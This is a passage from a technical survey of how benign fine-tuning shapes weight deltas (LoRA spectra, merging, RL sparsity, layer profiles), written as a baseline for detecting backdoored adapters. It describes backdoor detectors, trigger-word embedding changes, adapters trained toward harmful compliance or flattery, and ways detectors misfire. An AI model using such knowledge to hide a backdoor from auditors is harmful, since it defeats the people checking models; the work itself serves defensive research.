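where θ̄ is a critical strength that they calculate from the singular values of W alone. In their full fine-tunes, the strongest new direction typically reached only 0.5% and 0.8% of θ̄ because the delta was spread so widely. LoRA squeezes a comparable amount of change into at most r directions, and some of them cross the threshold. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one for 82% of matrices, and for 81% in six adapters downloaded from Hugging Face with unknown recipes. A constant guess, equal to each adapter's own median threshold, did as well on this test. However, the guess requires measuring the adapter first, and it can't predict which matrices will have intruders, which the theory did fairly well (AUC 0.89).

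Intruder counts also depend on the base model. With the same recipe at r = 256, Xie and Alanwar found intruders in none of the adapted matrices in OLMo-2-7B, 8–17% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 91% in Mistral-7B. All of these adapters were benign, so no single cut-off on the count would suit every base model.

Benign fine-tuning can leave strong new directions in the weights that contribute little to the task. Shuttleworth and colleagues took a rank-256 mathematics adapter for Llama-2-7B and reduced the strongest new direction, or intruder, in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Accuracy on the mathematics test fell by only 0.1%, while the damage that fine-tuning had done to general language modelling shrank by a third.

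### How LoRA settings change the spectrum

The effective rank of an adapter is often far below r. In an extreme case, *PoLAR* (2025), a paper on an alternative to LoRA, reports a benign LoRA delta from Llama-2-7B with an exact rank of 32 and a stable rank of 1.06, so one direction held 94% of the variance. In the 3 × 3 example, the top direction holds 93%.

One cause of intruder dimensions is the multiplication of B by A, which can widen the gap between strong and weak directions. If two directions have singular values of 2 and 1 in both matrices, and they line up, their singular values in the product are 4 and 1. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested this explanation by giving A equal singular values, freezing it and training only B. The number of strong intruder dimensions dropped sharply.

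The developer's choice of r also limits how even the spectrum can be. Spectral entropy can't exceed ln r, which is 1.39 for r = 4, 2.77 for r = 16 and 5.55 for r = 256. A detector that flags entropy below 1.5 would therefore flag every rank-4 adapter, whatever its training data. But raising r does not raise the effective rank in proportion. When Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems using reinforcement learning with α fixed at 32, multiplying r by 32 raised the effective rank less than fourfold. The table compares this result with other experiments in which the data stayed the same.

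| Setting changed | Model | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| r from 8 to 64 to 256, with α = 32 | Qwen3-8B | entropy rank 4.7, 13.8 and 18.0 | Kazakov and Javat |
| Batch size from 64 to 256, with r = 64 | Qwen3-8B | entropy rank falls from 13.8 to 8.9 | Kazakov and Javat |
| α from 2r to 8, with r = 768 | RoBERTa-base | effective rank falls from above 100 to below 50 | Shuttleworth and colleagues |
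| r from 8 to 256, with α = 2r | Mistral-7B | matrices with intruders rise from 49% to 91% | Xie and Alanwar |
| Learning rate halved, with r = 256 | Mistral-7B | matrices with intruders fall from 91% to 27% | Xie and Alanwar |

Qwen's training failed at r = 256, where the model answered only 2.3% of problems correctly, so few developers would publish such an adapter. The Qwen runs with larger batches also took fewer training steps (168 instead of 674), so either the batch size or the number of steps could have lowered the effective rank.

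Changing the scaling factor α/r after training multiplies every singular value by the same number, which changes the norm but not the entropy. Both can change if the factor is changed before training, because the adapter then trains differently. If a developer raises r but leaves α fixed, the factor shrinks, and the adapter tends to learn a delta that uses few of its directions. Some software divides α by √r instead of r, so at r = 64 the same B and A produce a delta eight times as large.

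At high ranks, intruders disappeared in RoBERTa-base but became more common in Mistral-7B, probably because the two experiments set the learning rate differently. Both used α = 2r, but Shuttleworth and colleagues lowered the learning rate in proportion as they raised the rank, while Xie and Alanwar's standard recipe used the same rate at r = 16 and r = 256. Halving the rate removed most of Mistral's intruders, so this difference could reverse the trend.

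The optimiser also affects the spectrum. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) compares single training steps of a rank-128 adapter for GPT-2 Small. With every optimiser, the steps came close to the maximum possible exact rank of 256. But AdamW's steps had low entropy and low stable rank, while steps from Muon, a newer optimiser, used a broader set of directions.

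Finally, the developer decides which matrices to adapt. The original LoRA experiments adapted only the query and value matrices in attention, while current practice is to adapt all seven matrices in each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, adapting only the query and value matrices leaves 160 of the 224 deltas at exactly zero. If every adapted matrix had a delta of the same norm, adapting all seven would make the total norm 1.9 times as large. A zero delta has no well-defined entropy. The formula in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) adds a small constant to avoid division by zero, so it would misleadingly give an all-zero delta an entropy of 0, the same value as for a delta with a single direction.

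Not every small adapter has a low-rank delta. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes several exceptions. LoHa multiplies two low-rank products entry by entry, which allows a rank of up to r², or 256 for r = 16. DoRA, another popular variant, rescales each column of W + BA, so the delta contains a rescaled copy of the base matrix and can have full rank. In Kazakov and Javat's experiments, DoRA's deltas had higher effective ranks than those of full fine-tuning.

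### What merging an adapter does to the evidence

If a developer merges an adapter into the base weights and saves the result in BF16, an auditor who subtracts the base weights gets the adapter's delta plus rounding errors. For typical weights, these errors have a norm of about 0.15% of the base norm and spread over all directions.

Suppose that a rank-16 adapter with a relative delta norm of 1% is merged into a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Rounding raises the delta's exact rank from 16 to about 4,096, but the rounding errors account for only 2% of its variance. The number of directions needed for 90% of the variance therefore stays at 16 or below, while the number needed for 99% rises to more than 800. If the adapter's 16 singular values were equal, each would be about 50 times the largest singular value of the errors. The auditor would see the singular values drop sharply after the sixteenth,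 and could infer that the fine-tune was a merged LoRA.

The cliff is less clear in practice. An adapter's update is seldom spread evenly across its directions, so the weakest ones may fall below the rounding error, and the auditor would then underestimate r. Rounding distorts very small deltas more. If the relative delta norm is only 0.1%, most weights of typical size round back to their old values, and the remaining changes no longer form a low-rank matrix.

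Merging also removes the separate matrices B and A. Doubling B and halving A gives the same product, so the auditor can't recover their individual norms from the merged weights. The auditor therefore can't compute features such as the ratio of the two norms, a feature tested in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026).

Repeated merging adds ranks, so two rank-16 adapters can give a delta of rank 32, and a long series can approach the rank of a full fine-tune. Intruders also accumulate. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on six tasks in turn, merging the adapter after each one, every task added its own intruders. *VeFA* (2025) reports a similar pattern in RoBERTa-Large, where the three tasks with the most intruders were those whose training had started from a checkpoint already fine-tuned on MNLI. An auditor who compares a model with a distant ancestor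 may therefore attribute earlier developers' intruders to the latest upload.

### Concentrated spectra as a warning sign

Several detectors use spectral concentration as evidence of a backdoor. *Z-PEFT* (2026), for example, combines spectral entropy, the share of the largest singular value, and a measure of how sharply peaked the singular values are. These features are plausible because a fixed response to a trigger may need few directions. But a benign LoRA delta also has few directions, because its developer caps its rank at r before training, and training often concentrates the spectrum further.

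A rule that flags low effective rank would mostly detect LoRA if the scan covered both adapters and full fine-tunes. Excluding adapter files would not solve this, because many full-size models may contain merged adapters. The rule could also miss a backdoor added through full fine-tuning, because training noise and the benign part of the task would spread the delta over many other directions.

Concentration can be informative only when compared with that of benign models with the same base and similar settings. An auditor can usually read r, α and the list of adapted matrices from a separate adapter's configuration file, but the learning rate and optimiser are often missing. If the adapter has been merged, the auditor has to infer even r from the spectrum, which is the same evidence the detector is meant to assess.

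## Continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

An auditor who can't obtain the full training recipe may still know the broad type of training, because model pages often name it. In continued pretraining, the model keeps predicting the next token of ordinary text, often for billions of tokens. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers instead. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers often count direct preference optimisation (DPO) as reinforcement learning, although it usually learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

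### Size

*What a Weight Update Buys* compares released checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. The last column of the table gives the ratio from the section on delta size, which is the shift in the model's outputs divided by the shift from a random weight change of the same size.

| Stage | Relative delta norm | Output shift relative to a random change |
|---|---|---|
| A stretch of pretraining | about 33% | about 1 |
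| Supervised fine-tuning | about 10% | about 5 |
| DPO | 0.01–0.1% | 400–23,000 |

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had ratios of 400 to 1,500, so a tiny delta can change a model's behaviour a lot. Part of the contrast comes from delta size, because the ratio falls as a delta grows. If the ratio were inversely proportional to delta size, a supervised delta of 0.1% instead of 10% would have a ratio of about 500, which is in DPO's range.

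The pretraining figure comes from original pretraining, so it is only a guide to what continued pretraining does. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) measured continued pretraining directly, then supervised fine-tuning of the same model. Averaged over 435 weight matrices and other components, the delta had a norm of 2.29 after continued pretraining, and supervised fine-tuning then moved the weights by another 0.358. The final model was 2.33 from the original base, less than 2% further than before supervised fine-tuning. If an auditor subtracted the original base from the final model, the resulting delta would therefore reflect continued pretraining almost entirely.

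The gap is much wider for reinforcement learning. *PRISM* (2026) studied mid-training, a form of continued pretraining on selected data shortly before the final fine-tuning. Mid-training changed the weights 370 to 580 times as much as the reinforcement learning that followed. Two different data mixtures produced deltas of nearly identical size and distribution, so at this scale the amount of training probably matters more than the exact choice of text.

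Supervised fine-tuning produces the widest range of deltas. Khilar's small benign models had deltas of 0.06–0.11%, no larger than the largest DPO deltas. Among companies' instruction-tuned models, *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* reports 0.6% for Mistral-v0.3, 4.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 11.0–15.6% for the Llama-3.2 models. The paper attributes Llama-3.2's large deltas to heavier reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is doubtful if a DPO stage adds at most 0.1%. More supervised training or a higher learning rate is a more likely cause. So is the models' small size, since the paper also found that Qwen models with fewer than one billion weights changed three to four times as much as larger ones.

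### Where dropping delta weights stops working

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, tested how much of a delta a model needs. Their method, DARE (Drop And REscale), has three steps:

1. Set each entry of the delta to zero with probability p.
2. Divide the remaining entries by 1 − p.
3. Add the result to the base weights.

With a drop rate of p = 0.9, an entry of 0.001 becomes 0.01 one time in ten and zero otherwise, so its expected value stays the same. Supervised fine-tunes usually still worked after losing 90% of their delta entries. WizardMath-70B, a mathematics model, still worked after losing 99%, but its 7B and 13B versions did not.

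The entries of these supervised deltas were mostly smaller than 0.002. After continued pretraining, entries could reach about 0.03, and DARE failed. Yu and colleagues showed this with WizardCoder-Python-13B, a programming model whose direct parent is CodeLlama-13b-Python. Meta had made that parent by training Llama 2 on 500 billion more tokens of code-related data. 80% of WizardCoder's delta entries lay within ±0.00018 when measured from Code Llama, but the same share needed a range of ±0.038, about 210 times as wide, when measured from Llama 2. Dropping 10% of the delta from Llama 2 reduced the model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 63.4% to zero.

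The size of the delta can explain the failure. An entry d becomes either 0 or d/(1 − p), so its variance is d² · p/(1 − p). Summed over the matrix, the error has an expected squared norm of

$$
\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \widetilde{\Delta W}-\Delta W\rVert_F^2=\frac{p}{1-p}\,\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F^2
$$

where the tilde marks the delta after DARE. If the delta is 0.5% of the base norm, dropping 90% of it adds an error of 1.5%. If the delta is as large as the base weights, dropping only 10% adds an error of 33%.

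WizardCoder's distance from Llama 2 is probably in the second category. About 60% of its weights differed from their Llama 2 values by more than 0.015. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports median weight magnitudes of 0.010 to 0.018 in five newer models. If Llama 2's weights are similar in size, the relative delta norm exceeds 100%, not far from the 141% expected between unrelated models. Long continued pretraining can therefore make a model look unrelated to the base it was trained from.

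A developer who applies DARE before publishing a model also changes its weight delta. At p = 0.9, DARE sets 90% of the delta's entries to zero and rescales the rest, which makes the delta's norm about 3.2 times as large. An auditor could mistake the zeros for a sign of reinforcement learning, which also leaves many weights unchanged.

### Sparse deltas after reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten public models before and after reinforcement learning. The models were trained with seven algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, which score answers the model has just written, and DPO. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6–15% in three supervised fine-tunes. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after about 8,000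 training steps.

Those figures count two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. An appendix repeats the count with a tolerance a thousand times finer, which is close to exact equality:

| Model | Algorithm | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B-DPO | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
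| deepseek-math-7b-rl | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus-7b-kto | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| mistral-orpo-alpha | ORPO | 53.2% | 50.4% |

The looser tolerance misses real changes in small weights. Neighbouring BF16 values are less than 0.00001 apart for weights below about 0.002, so such a weight can move to the next stored value and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a tolerance of 0.1% of the weight's size, which is equivalent to exact equality in BF16. By this test, 36–92% of weights stayed the same in twelve comparisons involving reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% in three involving supervised fine-tuning, a less marked contrast than under the looser tolerance.

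Longer training leaves fewer weights unchanged. In Zhu and colleagues' comparisons, the two models with the lowest shares of unchanged weights, 36% and 38%, came from a project with an unusually long training run of more than 3,000 steps. Three other models from the same parent kept 46–54%. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found that the share fell during reinforcement learning of models with one and four billion weights. In a run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, the share seemed to level off near 80%, so how fast it falls depends on the training recipe.

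### How rounding produces zeros

Suppose a weight is stored in BF16 as 0.010010. The neighbouring values are 0.009949 and 0.010071, so the weight must move by about 0.00003 before it rounds to a different number. The table shows how many Adam steps that takes if each step moves the weight by the learning rate.

| Learning rate | Steps in one direction | Steps with random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵, common in supervised fine-tuning | 2 | about 2 |
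| 3 × 10⁻⁶, Miahi and Belilovsky's reinforcement learning | 11 | about 100 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷, Mukherjee and colleagues' own DPO run | 62 | about 3,700 |

Training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small steps add up. A weight in the published BF16 file changes only when its 32-bit value crosses a rounding boundary, which is at most 1/256 of the weight's size away. Large weights therefore need larger movements than small ones before the file changes.

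This rule allows a rough conversion between the share of unchanged weights and the size of the delta. Miahi and Belilovsky report that the absolute values of Qwen2.5-7B's weights have a 5th percentile of 0.0008, a median of 0.0099 and a 95th percentile of 0.032. If every weight moved by the same amount, and had to move by 1/256 of its size to register, the results would be:

| Unchanged weights | Movement of each weight | Relative delta norm before rounding |
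|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.000003 | 0.02% |
| 50% | 0.00004 | 0.25% |
| 5% | 0.00013 | 0.8% |

So a delta only has to grow fortyfold to go from almost all zeros to almost no zeros. By the same estimate, a relative delta norm of 0.1%, the top of the DPO range, leaves about 80% of weights unchanged, close to the 76–81% in Tulu-3-8B-DPO. A typical supervised stage, with a relative delta norm of about 10%, should leave hardly any unchanged. The share of unchanged weights therefore largely reflects the delta's size.

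### How much of the sparsity is rounding

Mukherjee and colleagues describe about 70% of the weights in one run as untouched throughout training, and suggest that most weights receive no gradient. Miahi and Belilovsky measured the gradients while training five models from the Qwen2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families with GRPO on mathematics problems for 400 steps. At each step, about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the BF16 values stayed the same. A calculation using only weight sizes and the learning rate predicted that 95–98% would stay the same. These unchanged shares are for single steps, so they are higher than the shares for a complete run.

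Two further tests suggest that rounding causes the zeros. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, and most of the zeros disappeared. Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), whose result both Zhu's and Miahi's papers cite, found that the zeros mostly or entirely disappeared when they used 32-bit weights. Training can therefore update weights even when their BF16 values stay the same.

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation. The software they studied adds up updates in 32 bits, so a weight that kept moving in one direction would eventually cross a rounding boundary. They propose that reinforcement learning consistently concentrates its changes in certain parts of a base model. They compared which weights in one layer had changed in five models trained from the same parent with different data and algorithms. For each pair of models, they divided the number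 of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. The average ratio was 0.55–0.60 across the layer's matrices, against 0.37–0.47 expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues also found more overlap than chance, 60% against 37%, between two runs that differed only in their random seed.

Rounding could also produce some of this overlap. The runs start from the same weights, and in every run the small weights cross their rounding boundaries most easily. Zhu and colleagues found that the overlap vanished after they rotated the base model's weights without changing its outputs. But the rotation also changes which weights are small, so this test can't separate the two explanations. Their stronger evidence is that the changes formed bands along whole rows or columns. Weight size would explain the bands only if small weights clustered in those same rows or columns.

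The training data also matters, perhaps more than the algorithm. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on the model's own filtered answers, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on unfamiliar data left only 6.8–7.7% unchanged. Removing the penalty for drifting from the parent model's outputs made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged, compared with 69.8%). Some of these comparisons use public checkpoints, so differences in learning rate may explain part of the variation. Still, an auditor can't infer the algorithm from the share of unchanged weights.

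A software change could remove the zeros without changing the training. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) proposes rounding at random when the 32-bit weights are copied to BF16. A weight that has moved a tenth of the way to the next BF16 value would have a 10% chance of rounding to it. Published files made this way would contain many more changed weights, even if the 32-bit delta were the same.

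### Supervised fine-tunes can be sparse too

*TopoTuner* seems to contradict the finding that supervised fine-tuning changes nearly every weight. After full fine-tuning on GSM8K, only 14.6% of the weights in Qwen3-8B-Base, 27.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and 31.5% in Mistral-7B-v0.3 changed by more than 0.000001. On three other datasets, the shares ranged from 8.3% to 35.4%. So between 65% and 92% of the weights stayed the same, as in many models trained with reinforcement learning.

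| Source | What counts as a change | Unchanged after supervised fine-tuning | Unchanged after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | more than 0.00001 | 6–15% | 68.5–96% |
| Zhu and colleagues | any difference in BF16 | 0.6–18.8% | 36–92% |
| *TopoTuner* | more than 0.000001 | 65–92% | not measured |
| *PRISM* | more than 1% of the weight | not measured | over 93% |

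Precision during training is the more likely cause of *TopoTuner*'s low counts. The threshold can't explain them, because it is ten times finer than the one Mukherjee and colleagues used and should find more changes. *TopoTuner* reports training in BF16, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for Qwen and Llama. If the software kept no 32-bit copy of the weights, a step of that size would usually change only weights with a magnitude below about 0.005. In Llama-3.2-3B, where the median magnitude is 0.012, about 22% of weights would be that small if they followed a bell curve, which is close to the measured shares of changed weights for Qwen and Llama.

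If training had kept a 32-bit copy of the weights, the roughly 2,800 steps on GSM8K should have changed far more of them. By the random-sign estimate, each weight would have moved by about 0.0006, enough to alter nearly all of them. Even a tenth of that movement would have altered more than half.

*TopoTuner*'s LoRA counts also suggest that numerical precision affects how many weights count as changed. LoRA changed 1.341 billion weights in Llama-3.1-8B, or 16.7% of the model. The adapter covered four kinds of attention matrix, which together contain 1.342 billion weights, so nearly every adapted weight counted as changed. Rounding to BF16 would normally have returned some of them to their old values, which suggests that the adapter's product stayed in higher precision for the comparison. If so, the lower count for LoRA than for full fine-tuning on Llama is little evidence of which method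 alters a model more.

*PRISM*'s count has the opposite problem, because its 1% threshold treats every weight that moved by a single BF16 step as unchanged. Neighbouring BF16 values differ by only 0.4–0.8% of the weight. The share of weights that match exactly could therefore be much lower than the 93% that *PRISM* reports as unchanged.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning leaves 5–15% of parameters unchanged. This adds little independent support, because the models and results largely repeat those of Mukherjee and colleagues. A benign reference population should record both the threshold for counting a parameter as unchanged and the numerical precision, since a detector could otherwise misclassify a difference in software as a difference in training.

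### Sparse does not mean low-rank

Mukherjee and colleagues found that weight deltas after reinforcement learning had an average rank of 99.2–99.8% of the maximum in the four models they examined. A matrix can have few non-zero entries and still have full rank. For example, the 4,096 by 4,096 identity matrix has rank 4,096, although only 0.02% of its entries are non-zero. Changes scattered over 20% of a matrix will almost always have full rank too.

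This is the exact rank, which rounding can inflate, so the learning itself may need very few directions. According to a 2025 report by Schulman that Zhu and colleagues cite, LoRA adapters can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank 1.

Continued pretraining on code spread weight deltas more widely than ordinary supervised fine-tuning did. But an auditor still learns more about a delta's rank from knowing whether the model was trained with full fine-tuning or LoRA than from knowing the kind of training.

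### Training objective and training intensity

Deltas of similar size can still point in different directions, depending on what the training rewarded. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all with r = 8 on the query and value matrices:

| Adapters | Method | Number |
|---|---|---|
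| Healthy baselines | supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers | 10 |
| Trained to prefer harmful answers | DPO | 8 |
| Trained to prefer unhelpful answers | DPO | 6 |
| Steered towards harmful compliance or flattery | steering | 10 |
| Left over from an earlier test | DPO | 4 |

Steering involves no gradient training. Paul computed the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts and wrote it directly into the adapter matrices.

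Paul applied principal component analysis to the DPO deltas. The first component explained 20.6% of the variance and perfectly separated the harmful adapters from the unhelpful ones. It had almost no correlation with the number of training steps (−0.06). The second component correlated with training steps (0.59) but barely separated the objectives. In a pilot test, measures of spectral shape could distinguish the two objectives, but the size of the deltas could not.

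This supports comparing a suspect model with benign models trained for the same purpose, but the experiment was narrow. The DPO runs shared one recipe and differed mainly in objective and number of steps, so these two factors were likely to be the main axes of variation. On a model hub, differences in learning rate, rank and data could easily be larger.

Paul also trained classifiers that, on small held-out sets, perfectly separated the healthy adapters from the harmful DPO adapters and from the unhelpful ones, with an AUC of 1.00 in both cases. (AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one.) A classifier trained only on healthy and DPO adapters reversed the ranking on the steered ones, with an AUC of 0.00, scoring every steered adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter. Paul's explanation is that steering changes the weights in practically one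 direction, whereas gradient training spreads the change over several. None of the steered adapters could write coherent text, so they represent a real attack poorly, but the result shows that a detector can fail badly on a method absent from its training data.

The perfect scores on DPO adapters may have a similar cause. All the healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning, and all the harmful or unhelpful ones in those comparisons came from DPO, so the classifiers could have reached an AUC of 1.00 just by recognising DPO. Paul's collection has no benign DPO adapters to rule this out, so a detector trained on it might flag a harmless one.

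## How benign changes spread over layers and modules

Benign fine-tunes also differ in where they change the model. One may change every matrix, while another changes only the attention matrices in a few layers. A detector that looks for tampering in particular places therefore needs a baseline for how benign changes are usually spread across layers, and a measure of change that doesn't depend on matrix shape.

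### Computing a layer profile

Since larger matrices have larger delta norms, the auditor divides each norm by the square root of the matrix's number of entries:

$$
d=\frac{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F}{\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}\times n_{\text{out}}}}
$$

Here n_in and n_out are the matrix's numbers of inputs and outputs, and d is the root-mean-square change of a single weight. Suppose training moved every weight in Llama-3.1-8B by exactly 0.0001:

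| Matrix | Shape | Delta norm | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention key | 4,096 × 1,024 | 0.20 | 0.0001 |
| Attention query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 0.41 | 0.0001 |
| MLP gate | 4,096 × 14,336 | 0.77 | 0.0001 |
| Embedding table | 128,256 × 4,096 | 2.29 | 0.0001 |

The raw norms differ by a factor of 11 even though every module changed by the same amount per entry. For a whole layer, the auditor adds up the squared norms of its delta matrices, divides by their total number of entries and takes the square root.

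The relative delta norm also cancels the effect of shape, but it can rank modules differently because it divides by the magnitude of the base weights. A change of 0.0001 is 1% of a weight of 0.01 but 0.01% of a weight of 1.

*Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* ranks a model's components by the raw norm of their weight changes. The embedding table and the output matrix changed most, followed by MLP gate matrices in the middle and later layers. These are usually the largest matrices in a language model, so the ranking would be much the same if every weight had changed by an equal amount. The embeddings may have changed more per weight, since the model's earlier training data contained little Tibetan, but raw norms can't show this.

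The paper also reports a correlation of about 1.0 between the norms of the components' changes in continued pretraining and in supervised fine-tuning, and infers that fine-tuning stayed largely in the subspace of the earlier changes. Differences in matrix size alone could produce that correlation, and norms don't measure direction.

### Later layers usually change more

Within one model, each type of matrix usually has the same shape in every layer, so raw norms are good enough for comparing layers. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, trained 1,070 fine-tunes of 12 base models with about seven billion weights each, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The weights changed more in layers closer to the output. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*,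 found the same pattern in the attention matrices of released models, Mistral-7B and four sizes of OLMo2.

Developers can steepen this slope by giving later layers a higher learning rate. If the rate falls by 5% with each layer down from the top, the bottom layer of a 32-layer model trains at 20% of the top layer's rate. Since the delta's norm is roughly proportional to the learning rate, this alone could make the top layer change about five times as much as the bottom one.

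The peak can also be far from the output. Khan and colleagues compared five variants of their Laya fine-tune with the plain version, and the differences peaked at layers 1, 8, 10, 14 and 23 of a 28-layer encoder. Some of that scatter is probably chance, because the variants differed from the plain version only slightly more than two models trained with different random seeds differ from each other.

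Fine-tuning also changes some module types more than others. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports larger average changes in MLP modules than in attention modules between the base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion weights. If these are averages per weight, the MLPs' larger size can't explain the difference.

*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) breaks down the squared weight change by module type in a 120-billion-weight model that combines attention with Mamba layers, another way of relating the words of a text. The Mamba input matrices accounted for 52% of the change, the shared experts (MLP blocks that process every token) for 43%, and attention for 6%. More than half of the change was in the last third of the model. The module shares depend on how many weights each type has, so attention's small share doesn't show that individual attention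 weights moved less.

The layers that change most may matter least for the task. In Harada and colleagues' models, the gain in accuracy correlated best with weight changes about 60% of the way up the network, well below the layers with the largest changes. Khan and colleagues tested this directly by copying parts of four variants into the plain fine-tune. The output head held about half of the squared change, but copying it transferred none of the variants' new skills. Copying the embeddings and the lower half of the encoder transferred 44–100% of the gain. An auditor therefore can't clear a layer just because it changed little.

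### Changes in representations are a different measurement

Many claims that fine-tuning mostly affects the last layers come from studies of representations, the numbers a layer outputs for a given text. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) is the broadest such study, with 240 training runs on 15 models of 125 million to 6.9 billion weights. Billa measured how far each model's representations of 290 test inputs moved during fine-tuning at seven depths, after allowing for rotation. A line fitted through the seven values has a positive slope if the change increases towards the output. In the main set of runs with ordinary training, the slope was positive in 189 of 190.

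Later layers are closer to the training error and may get larger updates, which could explain the slope. To test this, Billa rescaled each layer's update after every training step, keeping its direction but setting its norm to exactly 0.1% of the norm of the layer's weights. The table shows the slopes for next-token prediction. In sequential blocks, the MLP reads the output of attention, while in parallel blocks both read the same input.

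| Model | Block type | Ordinary training | Equalised steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| Pythia-160m | parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| OPT-1.3B | sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

Among the small models, the slope persisted in those with sequential blocks and weakened or vanished in those with parallel ones. At 1.3–1.4 billion weights it persisted with both, so block type alone doesn't determine whether the slope persists.

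The slope also depended on the training objective. Under SimCSE, which pulls representations of matching texts together and pushes others apart, it vanished or reversed in all four small next-token models. Billa attributes this to early layers getting almost no gradient from SimCSE, so that forcing them to take full-size steps adds mostly noise.

These slopes can't serve as a benign baseline for weights, because each layer passes its changes on to the next. Equal weight changes at every depth can therefore produce representations that differ more and more towards the output. Representations can also change in layers whose weights don't. When Billa froze the bottom half of BERT-base and trained it to predict masked words, the representations a tenth of the way up still changed by 0.058, compared with 0.066 in the standard run. The frozen layers had a weight delta of zero, so the change presumably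 came from the embeddings below them.

### Adapters and the early layers

Whether adapters distribute their changes across layers as full fine-tuning does seems to depend on the task. In *NormTune*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on worked solutions to hard reasoning problems, using full fine-tuning, LoRA and two other adapter methods. For each layer, they summed the absolute changes of all weights in the seven attention and MLP matrices. The adapters changed the weights less than full fine-tuning did, even at rank 256, and the gap was widest in the early layers. On short commonsense questions and long government reports, rank-8 adapters did not fall markedly short of full fine-tuning in the early layers.

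Li and colleagues attribute the shortfall to conflicting gradients. In early layers, gradients from words that mark turns in the reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", partly opposed those from the rest of the text, which made the updates smaller. But they measured this conflict only in adapter weights, so it remains unclear why it would affect full fine-tuning less.

In both the adapters and the full fine-tune, the summed change in the most-changed layer was about six times that in the least-changed layer. A sixfold difference between layers is therefore not evidence of tampering by itself.

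NormTune measures each layer's change after 30 training steps and gives the least-changed layers a higher learning rate. It raised the average score of a rank-8 LoRA adapter on reasoning tests from 37% to 62%, so developers have a good reason to use it. The resulting adapters have unusually large changes in their early layers, and a detector calibrated on ordinary adapters could flag them.

### Embeddings, output matrices and normalisation weights

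The embedding table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a model reads only the rows of tokens in its input. If a token never occurs in the training data, its row gets a gradient of zero at every step and Adam leaves it alone. (Weight decay can still shrink the row slightly, but rounding often removes so small a change.)

This probably explains why 81% of the weights in Laya's embedding table stayed bit-identical, compared with 6–7% in the encoder layers. Half-precision rounding, the only cause Khan and colleagues mention, is unlikely to produce such a large gap by itself, because the embeddings had the same learning rate as the rest of the encoder. If 7% of the entries in the used rows rounded back to their old values, as in the encoder layers, about a fifth of the vocabulary occurred in the training texts. An auditor could test this explanation by checking whether the unchanged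 entries fill whole rows.

A token that occurs only once can still change its embedding row substantially, because Adam's running averages keep moving the row for some time after a single gradient. With the usual settings, each entry moves by up to 32 times the learning rate in total, about as far as an ordinary weight drifts in 1,000 steps with random signs. A rare trigger word could therefore leave one strongly changed row among thousands of unchanged ones, but so could a drug name or a surname in benign data. A detector that treats isolated changed rows as evidence of a trigger would flag many benign, specialised fine-tunes.

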